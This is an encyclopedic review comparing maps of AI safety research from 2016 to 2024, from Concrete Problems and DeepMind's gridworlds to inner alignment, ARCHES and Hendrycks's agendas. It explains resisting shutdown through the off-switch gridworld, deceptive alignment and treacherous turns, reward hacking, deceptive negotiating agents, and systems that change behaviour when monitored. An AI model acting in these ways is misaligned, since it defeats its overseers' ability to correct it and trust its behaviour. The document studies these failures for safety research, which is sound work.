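# Taxonomies of language-model safety research, 2021–2024, compared

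## What an agenda map does, and the maps that existed before 2021

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making a system try to do what some person or group intends or values. Since about 2021, most of this work has been about language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. People use them to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. The field is young, and researchers have never agreed on a list of its problems. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) noted the lack of consensus and cited four recent attempts to turn general worries into technical problems.

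An agenda map is a document that divides a research field into named parts to show what work is needed. Its top-level categories are its partition. A problem is central to a map if it has its own top-level category or section, and peripheral if it appears only in passing or inside another problem's section. The same problem can be central on one map and peripheral on another even if nobody has learned anything new about it, which is a good reason to read such maps side by side.

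### Agendas, surveys and inventories

A research agenda proposes work. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly large enough for a dissertation, and say they did not attempt a comprehensive survey. A survey reports existing work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) was meant to be an accessible, current collection of references on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every domain. An inventory records who is doing what work, or how much work is being done. An early example is a quantitative study called *AI safety* (2020), written because the field had many surveys but very few figures.

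The difference affects what an omission means. If an agenda omits a topic, its authors may have thought the topic unimportant, intractable, or somebody else's job. If a survey omits it, there may be no literature to report. If an inventory omits it, the compilers found nobody working on it.

In practice the genres overlap. The 2020 study took its technical headings from an existing agenda, so its counts reflect that agenda's view of the field. A survey also has to order its material, and its choice of order implies a view of what the work is for. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, arrange a very large literature around four objectives they want aligned systems to meet, which makes their survey partly an agenda.

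### Four questions for every map

An agenda map can sort problems, methods, harms, goals or research groups, and this choice largely determines which categories it has. Interpretability, for example, is the study of what happens inside a model and how to make it intelligible to people. It is an obvious category on a map of methods, but it has no natural place on a map of harms because a lack of interpretability does not in itself injure anyone.

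Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for machine learning and language processing researchers, especially junior ones looking for a topic, and gave priority to challenges that are "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)". Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* for AI researchers who already had some interest in human extinction as a technical subject. These two audiences will tolerate very different amounts of speculation.

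Agenda maps differ in scope. Some cover accidents but leave out deliberate misuse, and others cover the model but leave out the organisation that runs it. The omitted topics may matter just as much, and authors often say so when they exclude them.

The categories in an agenda map can overlap, so a problem may belong in several. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas of research do not match their four objectives one to one. Critch and Krueger list a research direction that serves several of their categories only under the earliest one. A late chapter in their report may therefore be short even if much research bears on its subject.

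### From a cleaning robot to specification, robustness and assurance

The best-known early map, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), covers only accidents, meaning cases where a designer wants a certain task done and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. It sorts five problems by where the design process went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

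Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. A cleaning robot may then cause negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Or it may engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on the formal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its own vision. In other cases the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot check for it often. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system well when human checking is scarce, and later authors extend it to tasks that people find hard to judge at all. Finally, the objective may be right but the learning may go wrong. Unsafe exploration means trying harmful actions while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and use, as when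 a robot trained in an office applies the same habits on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligent machines. They thought such scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents productively and likely to lead to imprecise speculation. They also set aside privacy, fairness, security, and economic and military effects, while supporting work on all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treats their list of problems as a commonly cited taxonomy, and pairs three of its definitions with real cases to look for difficulties that such frameworks do not adequately address.

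Leike and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the question of where the design went wrong with a formal test. They built eight small worlds for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Each world has a reward function *R*, which the agent observes, and a performance function *R\**, which is hidden from the agent and captures what the designers actually want. A failure is a robustness problem if *R* = *R\** and a specification problem if *R* ≠ *R\**.

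One of the eight worlds contains an off-switch. The agent's route to its goal crosses a cell that, half the time, halts it for the rest of the episode. A button slightly off the route disables the interruption. An agent that maximises the visible reward, *R*, presses the button. The designers want it to leave the button alone, so *R* differs from the hidden measure, *R\**, and the problem counts as one of specification. Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms in their worlds. In the specification problems, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure. The researchers pointed out that neither algorithm had any way to handle an objective it could not observe, which makes the result less damning than it sounds.

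The off-switch world is a small-scale version of the problem of corrigibility, which means that a system lets its overseers correct it or shut it down. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts why this is hard to write into a system's goals. A system that values shutdown too little resists it, while one that values it too much has a reason to provoke it. A system that is indifferent to shutdown has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome falls short of the best.

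Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, scalable oversight and problems with several agents because these were harder to express as a small grid of cells. The experimental tool therefore partly determined what their map covered. In 2018 Ortega and Maini, also at DeepMind, published a version with a third category, assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes assurance as understanding a system and keeping control of it, with interpretability and safe shutdown as the examples. The new category thus included interpretability, as well as shutdown, which Leike and colleagues had classed as a specification problem in 2017, though the problem itself was much the same.

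The quantitative study of 2020 also used the three-way division for the technical part of the field. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used it in a series of introductory briefs, while noting that it leaves out such matters as fitting AI into existing networks and training the people who operate it. DeepMind later used a different division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which is built around defences within the model and defences in the system around it, such as monitoring and access control.

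### Inner and outer alignment

A specification problem is a gap between what the designer wants and what the designer wrote down. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argued that there could be a further gap between the objective used in training and the trained model's own objective. Training searches for a model that scores well on a base objective. That model might itself search for actions that score well on an objective of its own. They called this mesa-optimization, and the model's own objective the mesa-objective. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the designer wants and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

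Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in training, so the scores don't show which goal the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

Goal misgeneralization is a related concept that covers many of the same failures but does not depend on any claim about internal search. It occurs when a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. Ji and colleagues give the example of a video-game agent that runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin after testers have moved it. They add that this can happen even when the reward is perfectly specified.

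The most worrying case in the 2019 paper is deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong objective behaves well during training because it predicts that it would otherwise be modified. Hubinger and colleagues give an example with two training episodes followed by three deployment episodes. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the model's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If the model goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in all three deployment episodes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought such worries to a wide public, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called the moment of defection a treacherous turn, when a system that cooperated while it was weak stops cooperating once its overseers can no longer prevent it.

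Hubinger and colleagues said the argument holds only if the model has an objective that extends across updates to its parameters, understands that training is selecting for something else, and expects the threat of modification to end. They did not know when training would favour objectives that extend across updates, and they left open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals that worried them.

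The split between inner and outer alignment is a narrow map. It divides sources of misalignment within a single system and does not cover misuse, institutions or conflict between users.

### ARCHES and the problem of many people and many machines

Critch and Krueger defined their scope by human extinction rather than global catastrophe in general, because extinction is more concrete and nearly everyone agrees it is bad. Their central concept is prepotent AI, meaning technology whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of people could stop or reverse. A system could meet this definition without being superintelligent, or even an agent in any strong sense, since rapid self-replication might be enough.

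Within that boundary, they sorted 29 research directions by two criteria. The first is whether one person or several delegate tasks to one AI system or several. The second is the human capacity involved: comprehension of what a system will do, instruction of it, or control when comprehension and instruction fail. They used the term "delegation" because "alignment" becomes unclear when the people involved disagree.

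The argument for the first scale is about incentives. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, and its makers and their rivals will want copies. Research on the simple case could therefore hasten a complicated one that nobody has studied. Critch and Krueger concede that ordinary politics might handle this, as it did when countries agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they do not claim to settle the matter. Still, they found a gap in the five earlier agendas they reviewed, which included *Concrete Problems*. None discussed existential risk directly, and they judged that four did not directly address systems serving several stakeholders.

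### Why language models unsettled these divisions

Most maps before 2021 took as their standard case a learning agent with a task, a reward and an environment to act in. Amodei and colleagues concentrated on reinforcement-learning agents and supervised learning, though they expected similar issues elsewhere. They also thought that systems which only give output to a human user, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential to cause harm. That view was reasonable in 2016, but it is awkward to hold about a program that will explain almost anything to millions of people.

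Unlike the robot, a language model is first trained to predict text and receives its task later in the prompt, the text a user gives it. Burden describes such models as the first to approach truly general-purpose systems, since a single model can summarise, add, converse or write essays depending on what it is asked. The 2016 definition of an accident presupposes a designer with a particular task in mind, but a language model's designer may never have thought of the task, and the user who sets it had no part in the training.

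The reward also changed. In learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Critch and Krueger had already mapped the method in 2020, when they placed a 2018 DeepMind proposal of this kind under preference learning. But once it became a standard way to train language models, the specification became a summary of what a particular group of raters preferred, rather than a formula that a designer could inspect, and the problem of specification became partly a problem of whose preferences count. Ji and colleagues point out that raters bring the biases of their backgrounds, that they struggle to judge complex work, and that a single reward model may fail to represent a diverse society.

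It also became harder to tell which kind of failure had occurred. Ji and colleagues consider a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless that gives a detailed harmful answer. If training would have scored that answer low, the model has learned the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization. If the answer would have scored high because the raters were inclined to reward helpful detail, the failure is reward hacking. The output is the same in both cases, so classifying the failure requires knowing how the raters would have scored the answer, which is often unknown.

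Jailbreaks also fit the older categories poorly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. DeepMind's gridworlds included robustness to adversaries, but the adversary was part of the agent's environment, whereas a jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Jailbreaks could reasonably be classified as a problem of robustness, misuse or specification.

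None of this made the old problems obsolete. Hubinger and colleagues expected that learned optimization could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system, and Critch and Krueger had avoided tying their categories to one type of AI. But the boundaries between problems no longer held. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) cited recent large-scale models as a reason for a new roadmap. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes that roadmap as taking a wider view of safety than the 2016 list, including monitoring and systemic effects. Anwar and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that language models raise many challenges the earlier agendas do not discuss. This criticism of the 2016 to 2020 maps is fair at least on jailbreaks, though people introducing a new agenda have every reason to find gaps in the old ones.

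## Two DeepMind lists of 2021: accidental misalignment and social harm

In 2021 DeepMind published two papers on what could go wrong with language models. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, March 2021) lists ways a designer's mistake could produce a badly behaved system. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, December 2021) lists ways a language model could hurt people. The lists look very different because the first divides the field mainly by cause and the second mainly by harm. They don't come from rival camps, since the papers share four authors, including Kenton and Weidinger, and work on the second began in autumn 2020, before the first came out.

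### Starting from the designer's mistake

Kenton and colleagues wrote about language agents, which act only by producing text. They contrasted these with delegate agents, which act in the world on someone's behalf, as the cleaning robot of 2016 does. They rejected the 2016 view that systems which only talk have little power to do harm. They started from a 2012 paper on "Oracle AI", an imagined machine of at least human intelligence that is kept in a box and answers questions. They dropped the assumption of human-level intelligence, which let them raise the same worries about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

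Kenton and colleagues defined alignment as getting an agent to behave in accordance with what a human wants. They acknowledged that this leaves open which human, or how many, and thought that beliefs about society's values might be the best target. Most of the paper is about a narrower problem, misspecification, which they defined as the designer's mistakes in specifying the task. Their category is broader than the one in the gridworlds paper, which classed a failure with a correct reward function as a robustness problem. Under their definition, such a failure can still be misspecification, because the specification includes the training data, the learning algorithm and the plans for unfamiliar situations.

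Misspecification can enter through the training data, because web text is full of bias and error that designers don't want language models to learn. GPT-3's developers used a program to filter web pages by how closely they resembled a higher-quality collection, but there was some evidence of bias in that collection too. Kenton and colleagues also expected that future models would soon learn from text that earlier models had written, which would make them more confident in their own output.

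It can also enter through the training process, whatever the data contain. Suppose people sometimes interrupt an agent while it learns, and the designer wants it to ignore the possibility of interruption. The standard algorithm Q-learning converges on behaviour that does this, but SARSA, another standard algorithm, does not. A designer who picks SARSA has therefore made a mistake even if the reward is correct. In the closest example for language, a question-answering system whose answers affect the world may learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, because these are easier to get right.

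The last source of accidental misalignment is a change of distribution, where the designer has not settled what the system should do with inputs unlike those in training. When someone asked GPT-3 which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, it answered as though the question made sense. Another user fixed this case and some others by including examples of good replies to nonsense in the prompt, but GPT-3 still gave nonsense answers to many nonsense questions.

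From these mistakes Kenton and colleagues derived four kinds of bad behaviour:

- Deception, in which a misleading signal draws a response that benefits the system, for instance by raising its reward. This requires no intention, so the term can apply to existing models.
- Manipulation, in which a person responds to the system's benefit because it has bypassed their reasoning, given them a faulty belief or feeling, or put them under pressure.
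- Harmful content, such as discriminatory text, instructions for making weapons, or dangerous advice to a troubled user.
- Objective gaming, their name for reward hacking and similar failures. A system that learned to write summaries, for example, ended up scoring well with its model of human preferences and badly with actual humans.

The evidence for the four problems was uneven. Several groups had already measured harmful content in language models, and there were two good examples of objective gaming. The evidence for deception was one experiment, in which negotiating programs learned to deceive by playing against themselves. Kenton and colleagues knew of no empirical work on manipulation by language agents, and they conceded that their definition of manipulation was broad enough to include a joke or a plot twist. They were worried about a system that manipulates people into giving it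 better feedback, or talks a human gatekeeper into giving it access to the internet.

### Starting from the person harmed

Weidinger and colleagues gathered risks from AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, studies of race and gender, civil society groups and news reports. They listed 21 risks in six areas and marked each as "observed" if it had already appeared or "anticipated" if it needed further analysis.

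| Area | Where the risks come from | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers true information that is private or dangerous | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives high probability to false, misleading or poor information | 3 | 0 |
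| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm on purpose | 0 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People converse with the model and trust it too much or treat it as human | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications spread costs and benefits unevenly | 2 | 2 |

This list mostly divides risks by harm, but "malicious uses" is a cause. A false news story belongs there if someone requested it and under misinformation otherwise. Stereotypes fall under discrimination when they appear in the model's text, and under human-computer interaction when a company gives its obliging assistant a woman's name.

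Weidinger and colleagues applied the labels "observed" and "anticipated" loosely, though some rest on solid cases. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, so the leaking of private information had clearly been observed. But they also marked as observed the risk that a model leads users into unethical or illegal acts, and their evidence was that GPT-3 did barely better than chance at matching virtues to actions, rather than a case of a user being led into such an act. They marked cheap disinformation as anticipated, although a student's blog post written by GPT-3 had already reached the top of Hacker News, a technology site, with few readers noticing. The split of 11 observed to 10 anticipated is therefore only a rough guide to where more analysis was needed.

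### One piece of medical advice on both lists

Weidinger and colleagues invented an exchange that makes a good test case. A user reports a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and asks whether their health is at risk. The chatbot replies that the user is probably just hungover. The symptoms are those of an aneurysm, which needs emergency treatment.

On the list of harms, this is a misinformation harm, specifically the observed risk of causing material harm through false or poor information. It arises because a language model learns which sentences are likely, and likely sentences need not be true. Training text contains novels, jokes and errors, but removing the false statements would not be enough. A model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign quite a high probability to "Leila owns a cat". For the same reason, Weidinger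 and colleagues did not think that larger models would fully solve the problem.

Their remedies therefore extend well beyond the model. They asked how accurate a system should be before anyone may deploy it, and wanted a broad range of people to help set such thresholds. They also called for policymakers and civil society to act together against misinformation in general, which is sensible but would not do much for the person with the aneurysm. Their general list of measures also includes limits on a model's release and changes to product design, which would be more useful to that person.

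Weidinger and colleagues also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on the more accurate one. Its wrong answers are fifty times rarer, so for the claim to hold, the average wrong answer must do more than fifty times as much damage. That is possible in medicine, since hardly anyone would act on advice from a chatbot that is wrong half the time. But Weidinger and colleagues gave no data on the claim, and it can't be a general rule.

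The list of misalignments has no separate category for false statements. The nearest heading is harmful content, which includes dangerous advice. The obvious cause is that the designer misspecified the data by training the system on web text that contains bad medical advice. The remedy is then to filter the data better and to measure and reduce harmful output.

But if the designer had trained the chatbot on people's ratings, and the raters liked reassuring answers, the false reassurance would earn the system a higher reward and count as deception under the definition that Kenton and colleagues adopted. They would call a wrong answer that brought the system no benefit an error. To prevent the deception, the designer would have to change what the training rewards, because better web text would not fix it. One proposal they discussed is debate, in which two systems argue in front of a human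 judge, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. They suggested that debaters might also need to look up and cite evidence, and admitted that any system with an incentive to convince people may learn to deceive them.

Someone using the list of harms can therefore classify the bad advice from only the transcript and the consequences, while someone using the list of misalignments needs to know how the designer trained the system. This makes the list of harms better suited to outsiders recording incidents, who rarely know how a system was trained. It is less useful to an engineer, because the label "misinformation harm" identifies what happened to the user but not which part of the system to change. Weidinger and colleagues seem to have recognized this, since they added a separate discussion of where each kind of risk originates. But they warned that the origin is only a partial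 guide to the remedy, and that a fix further downstream is sometimes easier.

The two papers also classify real cases differently. Both cite a test in which doctors tried GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients and it encouraged a mock patient to commit suicide. Kenton and colleagues list this under harmful content, while Weidinger and colleagues list it under misinformation. Each paper uses the negotiation experiment twice. Kenton and colleagues cite it as an example of deception, and also of objective gaming, because the programs drifted into a private language that their reward did not penalise. Weidinger and colleagues use it to illustrate how chatbots could manipulate users, and again under malicious uses, because the programs planned ahead by simulating the other side's replies, which could help a fraudster.

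### What each list leaves out

In March, Kenton and colleagues covered only direct harms caused by a fault of the designers. They explicitly set aside seven topics: malicious use, misuse by people who misunderstand the output, unfair distribution of benefits, uneven performance across languages and dialects, disputes over what an ideal output would be, undue trust, and job losses. All of these except the disputes over ideal output have a clear place among the 21 risks in the December list.

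Weidinger and colleagues, in turn, left out risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to the March paper for some of them. That description only partly fits the March paper, whose examples came largely from existing systems. Because of this exclusion, the six risk areas have no category for objective gaming or distribution shift, and deception by the system appears only within a risk about exploiting users' trust. Weidinger and colleagues also left out models that combine language with images, and most harms that arise before anyone uses the model, such as poor working conditions for data labelers.

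In 2024 Anwar and colleagues compared their agenda with earlier ones, including five that they said had compiled foundational safety problems. They judged the one by Kenton and colleagues to be the only one of the five exclusively about large language models, but too narrow because it dealt only with accidental misspecification. That criticism is correct, though Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged the limit themselves. Their paper was not quite exclusively about large language models, since its language agents also included programs that learn to play text-based games. Anwar and colleagues classed the list of harms as a review of harms and risks, not as an agenda. They described their own task as listing what researchers must solve to prevent such harms, although their sociotechnical part covers several of the same ones.

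### Later versions

The list of harms has been revised twice. A 2022 conference version renamed some of the areas. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many earlier lists, used that version as the starting point for its own categories, partly because it was among the most cited. The second revision, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), extended the scheme to images, audio and video. It kept six areas but changed what some of them cover. Human-computer interaction became "human autonomy and integrity", which includes systems that get around meaningful human control, a concern much closer to the alignment literature. The paper also gave unfair pay for data labellers, which was out of scope in 2021, as an example of socioeconomic harm.

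The 2023 paper also proposed testing for each harm at three layers: what the system produces, what happens when people use it, and what happens to society. In the aneurysm case, tests at the first layer would measure how often the chatbot gets such symptoms wrong, and tests at the second would measure whether users believe it. When Weidinger and colleagues sorted existing tests by harm and layer, they found 83 for representation harms, such as stereotyping, but very few for harms to autonomy or socioeconomic harms. Most tests covered only the first layer. A list of causes would have shown these gaps less directly.

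Neither group seems to have revised its list in 2025 or 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites the 2022 version of the list of harms, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) calls the scheme one of the most widely used. Some later work combines the two principles. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) builds on the list of harms to classify real incidents and separately records the underlying problem that led to each.

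The list of misalignments has a loose successor in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Three of the list's six authors were core contributors to the newer paper, which mentions the 2021 paper only as one of several earlier reviews. The newer paper has four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people or systems with no single one at fault. Misuse, which Kenton and colleagues had set aside, is one of the two areas that get most of the attention.

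Under these definitions, the hangover answer is a mistake if the system did not know it was wrong, and misalignment if it did. "Knowing" is meant very broadly and includes a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct, so a chatbot that had learned from its raters to reassure people might fit either category. The 2025 paper sets mistakes aside on the grounds that ordinary testing and safety engineering should make severe harm from them unlikely. It also covers only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, which excludes a single missed aneurysm.

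## Unsolved Problems in ML Safety and its rewriting for readers concerned with existential risk, 2021–2022

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at UC Berkeley, wrote with three colleagues in 2021, divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and a fourth area that he first called external safety and later systemic safety. Robustness means keeping the intended behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs, and monitoring means detecting hazards, misuse and unexpected functions in a model. Systemic safety means reducing risks that come from the setting in which people run AI systems, such as insecure software or poor decisions by institutions. In October 2021 Hendrycks described the paper to two audiences. Hendrycks (2021) previewed the first three areas in *Unsolved ML safety problems* on AIhub, a website about AI research. There he used the paper's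 own neutral terms, describing the areas as ways to withstand hazards, identify them and steer systems. He was franker in *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, issue 167 of a newsletter for people who follow alignment research. "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that he and his coauthors had avoided phrases such as "AGI" so as not to alienate machine learning researchers. They had left existential risk implicit, hinted at it, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He thought that research exclusively about AGI was a nonstarter for most academics and many people in industry. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he expected interesting problems and prestige to win them over better than philosophical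 argument. He then listed the paper's problems with the worry about advanced AI behind each one. The main correspondences were these:

| Problem in the 2021 paper | Worry about advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Proxy gaming, in which a powerful system exploits errors in the model that scores its behaviour |
| Black swans and tail risks, meaning rare and extreme events | A capable system meets an extreme event and starts optimising hard for the wrong thing |
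| Detecting anomalies and malicious use | Deceptive or rogue systems, engineered microorganisms, and inventions that destroy the civilisation that makes them |
| Honest outputs | Treacherous turns |
| Hidden model functionality | Treacherous turns |
| Value learning | Powerful optimisers need a better grasp of human values than people have |
| Value clarification | Humanity locks in mistaken values |
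| Unintended consequences | A system accidentally works against human values |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers take over powerful models or spread copies of them |
| Informed decision-making | Leaders act on gut reactions in a crisis |

Proxy gaming is reward hacking against a learned model of human judgements. The system searches for high-scoring actions, including those that score well only because the model is wrong. Someone who alters an image to fool a classifier searches in much the same way. The analogy is limited because most research on such attacks allows only tiny changes to the image, while an agent can try any action available to it.

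Inner optimization is the possibility that a trained model pursues an objective of its own. Hendrycks and his coauthors reframed this concern using systems theory, the study of how parts interact in complex wholes, because they expected this to convince more readers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a version of the argument in which a company splits its goal among departments, and some departments gain power and pull the company away from the original goal. This is easier to grasp than the mesa-optimization of Hubinger and colleagues (2019), but it is a slightly different problem because someone assigned the department its subgoal. Nobody assigns a mesa-objective, and the difficulty in the 2019 paper was that designers might not know it existed.

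### Twelve problems and the case against each

In June 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside openly stated existential risk as the motive in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. They wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already took the risk seriously, and said that much of the 2021 paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of it. They kept the four areas but changed their contents. They added power-averseness, which means training models not to gain more power than they need, and cooperative AI, which aims to prevent failures of cooperation among people and AI systems. They also gave transparency its own heading, although in 2021 Hendrycks had preferred narrower problems to a broad call for interpretability.

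They rated each problem from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They also listed criticisms, without necessarily agreeing with them. The table gives the ratings as numbers, in that order, with one or two of the criticisms for each problem.

| Area | Problem | Ratings | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Power-averseness | 3, 3, 2 | No army or company will want to limit its own systems |
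| Alignment | Honest AI | 3, 3, 2 | Researchers goad models into lying in contrived tests, and the detection tools are fragile |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | 3, 3, 2 | Ethics is too unsettled to hand to a machine |
| Alignment | Automated moral philosophy | 3, 3, 1 | Nobody will trust moral progress that a machine produces |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 3, 1, 2 | Most work concerns particular changes to images, and the defences make models much less capable |
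| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 2 | By the time a detector flags a rogue system, it may be unstoppable |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty | 2, 1, 2 | It helps operators but does not make the model less hazardous |
| Monitoring | Trojans | 3, 2, 2 | Behaviour that people hide in a model may not resemble a real treacherous turn |
| Monitoring | Transparency | 3, 1, 1 | Tens of millions of dollars have produced nothing solid |
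| Systemic safety | Cyberdefence | 2, 3, 3 | Better security in general may do little about existential risk |
| Systemic safety | Improving leaders' judgement | 2, 3, 2 | Forecasting may be too close to general intelligence |
| Systemic safety | Cooperative AI | 3, 3, 1 | Systems that cooperate well may also collude well |

Nine of the twelve problems have the top rating for importance, so neglectedness separates them more than importance does. All seven problems in alignment and systemic safety scored three for neglectedness, and none in robustness or monitoring did. But neglectedness depends on what counts as work on the problem. In response to the rating of cooperative AI, a reader pointed out that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. Whether the field is neglected depends on how many of those papers bear on existential risk,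 which the post does not say. Hendrycks and Woodside also rated problems they worked on themselves, including power-averseness. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave interpretable uncertainty three dots for importance instead of two, and called all their values rough estimates, which seems right.

The criticisms of transparency are by far the longest. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, the field lacked metrics and had missed its own goals, such as finding functionality that another person had implanted in a model. They also included a more general argument that people can't fully understand a system much more intelligent than themselves, because anyone who could reliably predict it would be about as intelligent. This would rule out complete understanding, but monitoring might only require detecting whether the system is lying.

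Surprisingly, Hendrycks and Woodside moved mesa-optimization and proxy gaming to the end, under "possible additional areas". They thought research on mesa-optimization would not be tractable until systems were more capable. Proxy gaming, which the 2021 paper had listed separately, looked to them like a mixture of adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of emergent functions. As a result, a map written for people worried about AGI has no heading for inner alignment. They made these choices because they limited the main headings to problems that suited experiments on existing systems and that researchers could pursue without making AI more capable in general.

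Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked backwards from eight speculative hazards to the research that could reduce each. Some matches are close, such as research on honest AI to reduce deception. For "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer govern themselves, the pair proposed better moral reasoning and power-averseness in models. These are weak remedies, because well-behaved models would not remove the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and Mazeika said leads organisations to give up control.

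### Risk as hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The 2022 paper also gave the four areas a common justification, borrowed from the analysis of industrial accidents:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard means how common and how severe a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how badly that contact affects them. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, notes on a course that uses the same scheme, illustrates the three terms with flu. The hazard is how common and severe the virus is, exposure is how often someone meets possible carriers, and old age or poor health increases vulnerability.

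In Hendrycks and Mazeika's account, alignment reduces hazard by making the model itself less dangerous, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three.

In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent propose payments, and each year the agent proposes 100 fraudulent ones worth $10,000 each. The hazard is $1 million a year. A monitor catches 80% of the fraudulent proposals, so exposure is 0.2. A second model reviews whatever gets past the monitor and approves half of the remaining frauds, so vulnerability is 0.5. The expected loss is $1 million × 0.2 × 0.5, or $100,000 a year.

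Halving any one factor cuts the loss to $50,000, and halving all three cuts it to $12,500. On these assumptions, a company should start with whichever factor is cheapest to halve, and it has no reason to treat alignment as more fundamental than monitoring.

But the calculation assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged. If better alignment training removes 50 of the 100 fraudulent proposals, and all 50 are crude ones that the monitor would have caught, the hazard halves. But 20 of the remaining 50 proposals still get past the monitor, so exposure doubles to 0.4 and the loss is still $100,000. Or if the monitor and the approving model come from the same developer and miss the same kinds of fraud, the approving model may accept all 20 proposals that the monitor missed, which would raise the loss to $200,000.

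Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that "×" merely indicates interaction between the factors, and that hazards are neither isolated nor independent. They also described how Volkswagen programmed engines to cut emissions only when monitored, and warned that an AI system might likewise change its strategy when watched. For such a system, the rate of bad behaviour measured in testing may be a poor guide to the rate after release. Multiplying the factors is therefore least reliable for deceptive systems, which were among the main reasons for writing the map. The scheme is still useful as a checklist, because researchers who use it have to say which factor a project is supposed to change.

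An extended version divides the product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. If people lose control of a powerful system, this ability may be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is then infinite. This conveys why extinction is different from fraud, but it can't help a researcher choose between two projects that both reduce existential risk, because both risks are infinite. The researcher would need estimates of how much each project would lower the probability of catastrophe.

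### The rule against capabilities externalities

A capabilities externality occurs when work on safety also makes AI systems more capable in general. In the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks gave the example of a researcher who trains a model on ten times as much data, finds that it detects anomalies better, and publishes this as progress in safety. The model is better at detecting anomalies because it is better at most things, including things that could do harm.

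Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and a proxy for general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image test. At a minimum, the method should improve the balance between the two. More cautious researchers should avoid any appreciable gain in general capability. The paper includes a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", which asks authors, among other things, to describe a way their own work could hasten catastrophe.

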